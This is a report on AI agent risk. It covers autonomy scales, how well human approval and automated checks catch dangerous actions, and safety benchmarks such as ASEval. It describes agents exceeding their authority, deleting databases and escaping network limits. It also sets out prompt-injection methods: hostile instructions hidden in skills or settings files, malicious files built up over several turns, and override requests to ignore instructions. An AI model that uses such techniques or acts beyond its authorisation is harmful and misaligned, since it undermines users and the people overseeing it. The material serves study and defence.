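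An interlock cannot prevent harm through conversation, because there is no motor to disconnect. Instead, a chatbot can stop a dangerous exchange and direct the user to a crisis service, a company can limit what it offers to children, and family or friends may notice that something is wrong. These safeguards are less certain than a relay, and they have to work over weeks or months instead of in a tenth of a second.

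### Does harm shift or accumulate?

Zhang and colleagues argue that when models gain tools, the consequences of a fault escalate from leaked data to the destruction of infrastructure and physical things. Their argument has four premises:

- A model without tools does harm mainly through what it writes or reveals.
- Tools let a model change things outside itself.
- Some of those things can injure people or damage property.
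- Faults in a model's reasoning carry over into its actions.

From these they conclude that the risk undergoes a "fundamental transition" from information to material damage.

A model without tools acts only through text, but a wrong dose or a damaging conversation can still lead to injury or death. The supposed move from information harm to physical harm therefore starts with systems that can already cause some physical harm.

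Tools let a model change things, as the deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS show. Some of the things models can control could also hurt people, since language models now direct humanoid robots on production lines. These examples don't establish how many agents could cause physical harm, but the number still seems small. Most agents, like the payer or the summariser, control no machinery.

Simulations give decent support to the claim that faults carry over into actions. Models in DESPITE and CAPSafe produced dangerous plans from incomplete reasoning, and the robot in the office walked into the bin because its model had the wrong location for it. But safeguards can stop a fault from causing injury. A relay stops the door whether the model is right or wrong, so the same model with the same error rate could be dangerous in one warehouse and harmless in another. Zhang and colleagues accept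 this in part, since they call for strict physical constraints and automatic cut-offs.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is too strong if "transition" means that physical harm replaces information harm. The premises show that agents can cause physical harm in new ways, but not that they will cause less information harm. The door controller still reads invoices and can still send one supplier's prices to another. The best-documented result of ARTEX, an AI tool that takes actions, is a very large leak.

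Agents add physical harm to information harm, and often cause both at once. In a single mistake, physical harm can replace information harm. For example, the supplier mix-up that once produced a false sentence may now lower the door before anybody has read a summary. Across all of the assistant's work, however, the company now faces a new kind of accident as well as the old ones.

The added harm is not always worse, although the word "escalate" also suggests that it is. CAPSafe counts an open fridge door as a physical hazard, but few people would consider it worse than the exposure of 67,000 people's personal details. A leak can also lead to physical harm later, for instance if it reveals the address of somebody hiding from a violent partner.

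A weaker version of the claim could still come true. Physical harm might become a larger share of the harm AI systems cause if companies connect agents to machines faster than they add interlocks. To check this, researchers would need accident reports that record whether a language model issued the command, and data on how many hours agent-connected machines had operated.

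## Does risk rise with autonomy?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with autonomy, and conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Their scale ranks agents by how much of the program the model determines. They claim that people cede more control to agents higher on the scale, and that more risks to people arise as a result. At the top, they argue, the risks to safety, including loss of life, outweigh the benefits, which they consider unclear. They prefer semi-autonomous systems.

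If risk rises with autonomy, a manager should worry more about an invoice assistant each time a clerk stops checking part of its work. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because companies rarely change an agent's autonomy without also changing its tools or tasks.

### Fourteen values and three patterns

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and identified 14 recurring values, such as privacy and efficiency. They judged how rising autonomy affects each value, but did not measure harm. They sorted the results into inherent risks, which come from the underlying model; amplified risks, which grow with autonomy; and countervailing risks, which come with benefits.

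| Pattern | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Accuracy, consistency, equity, humanlikeness, sustainability, trust, truthfulness | A model trained on unfair human data can treat people unfairly at any level |
| Amplified | Accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust, truthfulness | An agent with access to phone conversations and social media publishes intimate details |
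| Countervailing | Assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance, sustainability | An agent completes more tasks alone, but its user spends hours tracing its mistakes |

Several values appear in two rows. Accuracy, for example, carries an inherent risk that autonomy increases. A program without tools can output a false sentence, an agent with tools can choose the wrong tool because of that sentence, and a multi-step agent can make a long series of errors based on it.

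Nine of the 14 values carry amplified risks, but the count means little because the values overlap. Accuracy, consistency and truthfulness all suffer when a model produces wrong output, and the entry for trust mostly refers to other entries. Some labels are also debatable. Mitchell and colleagues mark humanlikeness as an amplified risk, but they explain that its benefits and risks are present at every level. They mark safety as purely amplified, although the same entry mentions robots that could defuse bombs. A remote-controlled robot could do that too, so this benefit may depend little on autonomy.

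### From ceding control to causing harm

People cede control as autonomy rises, almost by definition. The claim that ceding control raises risk needs more support, and some of the reasons Mitchell and colleagues give concern other factors. In discussing flexibility, they describe an agent that could drain a bank account it has access to. That danger comes from the access, which a company can grant or withhold at any level of autonomy. In discussing safety, they blame broader system access and more sophisticated chains of actions as well as reduced human oversight. An agent with all three is surely more dangerous, but it is unclear how much of the danger comes from the reduced oversight.

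The security argument is stronger. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code may get around that block in a way no developer foresaw, so autonomy itself expands what the agent can do. OpenAI's agents did something similar in 2026 when they turned an internal package service into a route to the internet. The argument applies best to agents that are good at hacking, and much less to one that writes spreadsheet formulas.

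Agents also exceed their authority without an attacker's help. The benchmark *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) compared cases with and without an attacker in 87 controlled pairs, and found unauthorised actions 23.5% of the time under benign pressure and 17.6% of the time under malicious injections. This gives the second premise some support, since a person who had to approve those actions could have refused, though they might not have.

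Mitchell and colleagues' claim that there is "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents is the weakest part of their argument, because they also say that assistiveness increases with every level of autonomy. They even suggest that highly autonomous agents might find solutions to environmental problems that people would not foresee. They may mean that a fully autonomous agent offers little that a semi-autonomous one could not. That would be reasonable, but supporting it requires comparing the top two levels, which they do not do.

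Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. The example is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a weaker reason to require human checks on an agent that sends meeting reminders, because the main reason for a human check in 1980 was the size of the possible disaster.

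Later writers have sometimes treated the argument as more empirical than it is. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites it as having observed that risks to people increase with autonomy. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts the concerns but replies that agents can work within a delegated scope and with authenticated credentials. These measures mostly limit an agent's action-space, and they can apply even when nobody is monitoring it.

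### A narrow agent that nobody watches

An unsupervised agent with narrow powers can be safer than a supervised one with broad powers. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent is one example. In the earlier expected-harm model, the reviewed agent's expected harm was 200 times that of the unreviewed, read-only agent.

This reply refutes the claim that a more autonomous agent is always riskier than a less autonomous one, but not the more careful claim that a given agent becomes riskier if people stop supervising it and nothing else changes. Mitchell and colleagues could accept the reply and still say that the calculator agent would be slightly safer if someone checked its sums. They come close to this position when they write that the merits of a semi-autonomous system also depend on the complexity of its tasks and the nature of human involvement.

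The manager needs to compare different agents to help decide which to review first, and the same agent with and without supervision to help decide whether the clerk's time is well spent.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) rated risk and autonomy in real use. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that its Claude models made through its public API, and Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions, and a high score means it operates independently. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores.

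| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal API keys (passwords for programs) | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
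| Monitoring the health of computer systems | 1.1 | 8.0 |

A mistake with sodium, which reacts violently with water, could injure someone even if the agent follows its instructions closely. The monitoring agents work almost alone but only check whether systems are running properly. Both clusters illustrate the reply about narrow agents.

We can't tell from these clusters how risk and autonomy are related overall, because Anthropic listed them for scoring high on one scale or the other, and a list chosen that way tends to show a trade-off even where none exists. Across all the clusters, Anthropic describes the region of high risk and high autonomy as "sparsely populated but not empty". This may be because customers are keeping control of dangerous work, or because the sample contains little of it.

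The overall figures are fairly reassuring. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73%, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, though they include minor ones such as emailing a customer.

The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's ratings, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

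#### What the scores leave out

The risk score mostly measures severity, but supervision mainly affects likelihood. If a company removed the reviewer and twice as many errors got through, the score could stay the same. The study therefore cannot confirm or refute the claim that ceding control raises risk.

Customers also choose how much autonomy to allow. If they closely supervise agents doing dangerous work and let agents do harmless work unsupervised, autonomous agents will look safe even if autonomy makes each agent more dangerous. Doctors face the same problem when they compare patients who received a strong drug with those who did not, because the sickest patients are the most likely to get it.

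Anthropic acknowledges further limits. The data cover one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Claude assigned the scores, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. It analysed each call in isolation, so it could not detect steps that were harmless individually but harmful together. It also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, so the cryptocurrency trades may never have taken place. Anthropic suspects that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Some agents that looked unsupervised may have had a human reviewer later in the process.

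A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), extends the data to April 2026 but has no new risk scores. It covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and sessions with users of at least intermediate skill were about twice as likely to end in verified success. Longer stretches of independent work were therefore associated with better results, probably because skilled users give clearer instructions and notice more errors. A novice who gave an agent the same independence might do worse, so a simple comparison of autonomy and results could be misleading.

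### Whether approval reduces risk

People approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience with Claude Code. In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar progression, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

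Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving every step to intervening when something needs correcting. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* likewise concludes that oversight changes form instead of disappearing. That may be right, but even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and many interruptions have little to do with danger. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't count how many did.

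Auto-approval need not reflect trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes people clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. This approval fatigue leads to rubber-stamping. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

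#### How many errors people catch

Experiments suggest that human approval of an agent's actions catches some errors but misses many. The lowest catch rate comes from a test in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might refuse more often.

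Ordinary users did better with everyday tasks in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Fatigue is unlikely to be the main explanation, since the whole session took about 11 minutes. A second group decided on only ten actions, while a model handled the rest, and this group approved a slightly higher share of the unrequested ones (46.1%).

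Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since Yan counts any action outside the task as overreach, whether or not the user was happy to have it done. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Without the airport call, the approval rate falls to about 32%.

Another group in the same study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action, but their reported sense of control was not reliably lower.

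Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants with stronger Python skills did better, but frequent users of agents did no better than others.

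A visible failure made participants more careful only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer's attention can fade after a single success. This is a problem for the manager, because the invoice assistant will be right nearly all the time.

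#### Better questions, or fewer of them

People also need to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or uninformed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved an uninformative prompt, such as a short command that ran a script of unknown content. The 80 cases support Mitchell and colleagues, since a reviewer might have stopped some of the damage. But the reports do not include sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they cannot show how much letting agents act without asking raises the risk.

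Asking more often can even make an agent less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Figures based on the paid testers show how. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, including four dangerous ones spread evenly through the session. A reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the reviewer has to approve everything, the average number caught is

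0.17 + (3 × 0.05) = 0.32

Suppose instead that a filter sends the reviewer only 20 actions, including three of the four dangerous ones. The average number of dangerous actions caught rises to 3 × 0.17 = 0.51, even though the fourth goes through unchecked. The filter has to select at least two of the four to do better than sending the reviewer every action. Even with this filter, more than three dangerous actions get through on average, so the company would gain far more by removing the permissions that make them possible.

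An automated check can replace most of the prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, uses a model to review each action and block risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89%). People refused only six that it allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode raises an agent's autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, so this seems to be evidence against the claim that ceding control raises risk, though users who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't, and the safety systems may flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. Anthropic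 also has a commercial interest in a product that runs longer without stopping. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Other forms of human supervision can also help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on websites with deceptive designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. The agents avoided these tricks better when a person watched and could take over, although supervisors focused too narrowly and found the work mentally demanding. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent and reviewed its finished work. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission. The clerk might therefore do more good by reviewing the week's payment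 plan than by approving payments one by one, although that review would miss any mistakes the assistant makes later.

### Data that would isolate autonomy

To measure the effect of autonomy on risk, researchers would have to vary supervision while keeping the agent's model, tools, permissions and tasks the same. Two existing experiments each supply part of this method. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) varied only whether models had working tools, keeping the prompts and the safety rules for transferring money the same. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) varied autonomy by requiring the agent to get approval for every message, only for messages that might contain sensitive information, or for none. But it measured people's trust and privacy concerns, which may have little to do with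 actual harm.

The invoice company could combine the two methods by randomly assigning invoices to four versions of the payer, with or without the clerk's approval and with payments capped at £50 or £5,000. If supervision reduces risk, losses should be higher without approval under both caps. If the reply about narrow agents is right, the unsupervised £50 version should lose less than the supervised £5,000 version. Both predictions could come true. The trial would also show whether the clerk's approval saves more money under the higher cap, which the manager needs to know to decide where to use the clerk's time.

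The company would need to record every error, including those the clerk caught, along with the cost of each and how long it went unnoticed. It could plant a few harmless errors to measure how well the clerk was checking.

Serious harm is harder to study because it is rare. If it occurred in one in 1,000 sessions without approval and one in 2,000 with approval, a trial would need about 47,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many sessions, but the large AI providers do.

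The change to auto mode offers a partial substitute. Anthropic made it the default for some plans on 14 August 2026 and left it optional on its Enterprise plan. Researchers with access to the data could compare how the rate of harmful sessions changed in each group, which would avoid relying on users who had chosen a mode for themselves. The comparison would measure the effect of replacing a person with an automated check. Researchers would need a third group to measure the effect of having no check, and they could responsibly run it only on copies of real systems, where deleting a database would harm nobody.

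## Using the taxonomies to test and rate agents

Suppose a seller tells the invoice company that its assistant is "level 4", that the underlying model can do a job that takes a person three days, and that the assistant acted unsafely in 5% of tests. The level describes the autonomy the seller has given the agent, which depends on settings such as when it asks for approval. The three-day figure measures the autonomy the agent could sustain, or how hard a task it can finish without help. The 5% figure measures the harm it does when it acts, at least under test conditions.

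None of these figures can replace another, because a very capable model may have to ask the clerk before every payment, while a weak one may run unattended all weekend.

### Reading autonomy from the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated agents by reading their code without running them. This costs little and avoids any damage the agents could do while running. They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Developers set many limits explicitly in AutoGen. For example, one setting determines whether an agent waits for human input always, never, or only when it is about to stop.

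Three researchers scored each application as low, middle or high on five attributes. The last column gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Attribute | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Isolated, with limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Reaches both the internet and the machine it runs on | 0.60 |
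| Orchestration | Steps in a fixed order | No set end to the interaction | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

The raters' overall agreement score was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. But the raters agreed least about an agent's possible actions, which largely determine how much harm it can do. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, so a rater who checks only the standard settings may miss a payment tool written elsewhere.

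This definition of autonomy is broader than Feng and colleagues', because actions and environment belong to the action-space. Keeping the five scores separate avoids most of the confusion. Eight of the ten applications scored high on actions, and seven scored high on the human-in-the-loop attribute, meaning they never consult the user.

The settings can also be misleading. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. An application can consult a person through one agent while several others work unsupervised. According to Cihon and colleagues, two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, work this way. The scoring rules put mixed settings in the middle, yet Dream Team scored high on the human-in-the-loop attribute and GraphRAG scored low.

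Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, so whoever writes a framework's defaults may influence the autonomy of many agents. One exception, Composio, consistently overrode the defaults so that code would run outside a protected environment.

### Thirty products rated from public documents

Buyers usually can't read a commercial agent's code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, instead relies on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, without running experiments on the agents. It covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents chosen from 95 candidates. For each agent, it records 45 fields, covering its developer, tools, approval rules, safety tests and other details as of 31 December 2025.

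One of the fields is a level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale. The ratings differ by type of product.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual levels | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | Perplexity at 2, but its Deep Research mode at 5 |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | Perplexity Comet at 4 to 5, but ChatGPT Atlas at 2 to 4 |
| Enterprise, during design | 13 | 1 to 2 | Salesforce's agent builder at 1 |
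| Enterprise, once deployed | The same 13 | 3 to 5 | Salesforce's resulting agent at 3, HubSpot's at up to 5 |

The enterprise products show why the timing of a rating matters. A manager might build the invoice assistant step by step in a visual editor, approving each part, and then set it to start whenever an email arrives. A rating based on the editor would miss the later period, when the assistant pays suppliers without the manager's involvement.

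The Index also records whether developers publish safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" and reports that only four disclose such evaluations: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. It gives no cut-off for "frontier". Gemini 2.5 Computer Use doesn't appear under that name among the 30 products, so the true share may be slightly lower.

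The Index covers only what companies make public, so a company may have run a test without publishing the result. Still, buyers can't use results that sellers keep private. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lead author Leon Staufer argues that safety also depends on the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, so evaluating the model is not enough.

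It is less clear whether the most autonomous products disclose the least. The university's February 2026 article reported that browser agents were missing the most safety information, with 64% of the relevant fields missing. In the full paper, enterprise agents were missing the most, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat agents at 44%.

### Whether raters would agree

Feng and colleagues placed OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, at level 2, while the Index puts browser agents in general at levels 4 to 5. Much of the difference comes from the products rather than from a change of mind by Feng, who worked on both. The Index rates OpenAI's later agents, ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, at levels 2 to 4, a range that includes Operator's level. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, whereas the browser agent Comet continues on its own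 once it has a request.

A range of three levels out of five is a rather loose rating, though. The published range would fit both a rater who gave Atlas level 2, where the user shares the work, and one who gave it level 4, where the user only approves it. The Index's description of Comet is also ambiguous. It says that users have no means of involvement while Comet works, which fits level 5, but then says that they cannot *easily* intervene, which might lead a strict rater to choose level 4.

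The boundaries between levels are uncertain even in the Index's entry requirement. Agents had to reach level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale to be included. Staufer and colleagues treat this as equivalent to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, at which an agent does most tasks independently but relies on its principal for critical decisions. That seems closer to Feng and colleagues' level 3 or 4, where the agent does most of the planning and work.

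No published figure establishes how well raters agree on these levels. The Index's seven annotators each completed particular fields for all the agents, which helps consistency. A second person reviewed every entry, and these reviews found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 entries. But reviewers who see the first answer are more likely to accept it than they would be to reach it independently, and most of the entries concern facts such as release dates. The closest measurement is the AutoGen pilot's agreement score of 0.65 for human involvement, but its raters used three levels and source code rather than five levels and marketing pages.

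Two people who hadn't worked on the scale could rate the 30 agents separately, using the same configuration of each agent. Otherwise they might rate different configurations, and Claude Code alone ranges from level 1 to level 4 depending on its mode.

### How much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues object that code inspection cannot capture how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", which gives the agent more help each round until it reaches a success threshold, T. An agent that reaches T alone is at level 5, one that needs the user to approve or reject actions is at level 4, and one that also needs advice is at level 3. The user, who may be another AI agent, records every contribution, and the evaluator uses that record to assign a level.

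Suppose the invoice assistant handles 78% of test invoices correctly on its own, 86% when the clerk can approve or reject its actions, and 94% when the clerk also gives advice. The assistant is at level 3 if T is 90%, level 4 if T is 80%, and level 5 if T is 75%. The level therefore means little unless the evaluator publishes the threshold and the tasks.

The procedure can take five rounds for a weak agent. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there. They sketch the method but report no results from it.

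The result is most useful as a measure of how much autonomy an agent could sustain. If the clerk's company runs the assistant at level 5 but an assisted evaluation rates it at level 3, the company is giving the assistant too little help.

The method could also improve tests for dangerous abilities, which usually record only whether an agent succeeds alone. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that fails alone but succeeds after one simple approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval, because a malicious user would gladly approve.

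### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

To find it, METR times people on a large set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The model nearly always succeeds at tasks that take people a minute and fails more often as the tasks get longer. The curve has roughly this form:

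probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and find that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes the tasks more loosely as about a work week.

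A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on only half of tasks that long, a rate a manager would hardly accept for work such as paying invoices. A company that wants reliability can therefore delegate only much shorter tasks. With β set at 1 for illustration, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

The tasks also differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences for the original task set, which includes automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents and few tasks that punish a single mistake. The last difference matters most for safety, because a programming agent can run its code, see an error and try again, but an agent that makes a payment can't always get the money back.

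The November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. These results limit what a 27-hour horizon implies about other jobs, but they don't cast doubt on the models' rapid gains on checkable tasks.

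#### Why a time horizon is not a level of autonomy

A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long an agent runs or whether anyone supervises it. The unsupervised calculator agent runs all day on sums that would each take a person a few seconds. A model with a 27-hour horizon may be used to draft two-line emails that a clerk approves one by one.

Some researchers have nonetheless matched task lengths to autonomy levels. Cihon and colleagues include a table that compares METR's tasks with the SAE driving levels, with day-long tasks at level 4 and tasks of a week or a month at level 5. By that measure, the invoice assistant would rise by a level whenever the company installed a better model, even if the clerk still approved every payment.

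The horizon instead shows the manager how far the company *could* reduce supervision before the work suffered, but not what would happen when the model fails. An attempt that leaves a spreadsheet unfinished and one that leaves a database empty both count as failures.

Horizons also depend on how much computing the tester allows. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the horizon for hacking tasks at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with models limited to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). When AISI tested two newer models on a whole network, one of them typically used 73 million tokens.

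### From scoring text to scoring actions

Testers can usually judge a chatbot's safety from its answer alone, but an agent may write "I can't make that payment" after it has already made the payment. To test an agent, testers therefore give it tools in a simulated or isolated environment, record every tool call, and check what it did or what changed.

Early tests covered parts of this. ToolEmu used simulated tools, R-Judge tested models only on judging records of completed interactions, and AgentHarm focused on openly harmful requests. The models tested are now several generations old.

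*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) criticises early tests, including ToolEmu and AgentHarm, for relying on fixed sets of tools, simulated actions or sessions with no lasting memory. Its test runs each case in a fresh, isolated environment using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can execute commands, edit files and install add-on "skills".

#### Three classes of failure

ASEval groups failures by how they show themselves. The last column matches each class to the kinds of harm.

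| Class | What goes wrong | Examples | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary breach | The agent gets past a limit on its behaviour | Escaping its isolated folder, gaining administrator rights | None yet, but it makes others possible |
| Persistent-state corruption | Something the agent keeps for later becomes hostile or false | A malicious skill, a poisoned memory, altered settings | Infrastructure harm, or information harm later |
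| Harmful operation | The agent does damage with tools it may legitimately use | Leaking passwords, deleting files, using up computing capacity | Information or infrastructure harm |

The classes are useful for deciding what to inspect after an attack. For example, a company can undo a deletion while its agent still has a poisoned memory that affects next month's payments. No class covers physical harm, and the classes are less useful for judging severity, since a leaked password and a deleted server both count as harmful operations.

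To build the test, three language models first wrote 742 harmless conversations in which a user asks for ordinary work on files, code or web pages. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, then altered them to make 1,512 dangerous versions. In 786 of these it used 22 attack techniques already known from chatbots, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. In the other 726 it used 12 techniques designed for agents, which hide the danger in three main ways:

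- **Over time.** The user asks the agent to add a harmless-looking line to a file in each message, then to run the file, which has become a malicious program.
- **In a place the agent trusts.** The user's request is innocent, but a skill or settings file that the agent reads contains hostile instructions.
- **Among ordinary work.** A request to export every database password appears in a list of sensible repairs, or a vague request to "clean up the workspace" leads the agent to delete too much.

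The vague request needs no attacker at all, so ASEval tests for some mistakes as well as for manipulation.

#### What ASEval found

Ma and colleagues ran OpenClaw with 11 models and tried each dangerous case three times. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did the harmful thing.

| Model | Known attacks, at least once in three tries | Agent-specific attacks, at least once | Agent-specific attacks, all three times |
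|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 2.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 5.6% | 16.7% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.5% | 64.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.3% | 77.7% | 43.7% |
| Average of all 11 | 22.9% | 47.4% | 21.8% |

The 47.4% average counts an attack as successful if any of three tries worked, so it is higher than the chance that a single try succeeds, which is about 34%. That lower figure is the average of the shares of attacks that worked at least once (47.4%), at least twice (34.1%) and all three times (21.8%). Both figures describe attacks chosen to be difficult, and neither measures how often a company will face them.

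The safer agents weren't necessarily less useful. GLM-5.1 had one of the lowest failure rates and also completed the largest share of harmless tasks, 94.6%. Among the three Qwen3.5 models, the larger ones failed less often.

An overall score could hide a serious weakness. The agent using GPT-5.4, the safest model overall, failed 33% of the agent-specific cases involving malicious skills. Across the models, the failure rate for sending data to an outsider under agent-specific attacks ranged from 0% to 100%. The invoice company should therefore look at the scores for the categories its assistant is exposed to. The malicious-skill score matters little for an assistant that can't install skills.

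The attacks most relevant to the fraudster's invoice succeeded less often. Hostile text that arrived through a single tool result, such as a web page, worked at least once in 13.6% of cases, compared with 40.9% for a single user message and 51.3% for attacks spread over several turns. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents give more weight to their users than to tool results, and that OpenClaw's own warnings about outside text also help. The comparison isn't exact, because attacks that use different routes also tend to differ in design. Many of the worst results assume a user who is hostile or who pastes in hostile text, which may not be true of the clerk.

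Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the results. As a check, people labelled 200 records without seeing its verdicts, and in only seven cases did they disagree with it about whether the harm had occurred. This is good evidence that the scoring works, but it doesn't show that attacks written by one model resemble those that criminals write.

### The UK network test

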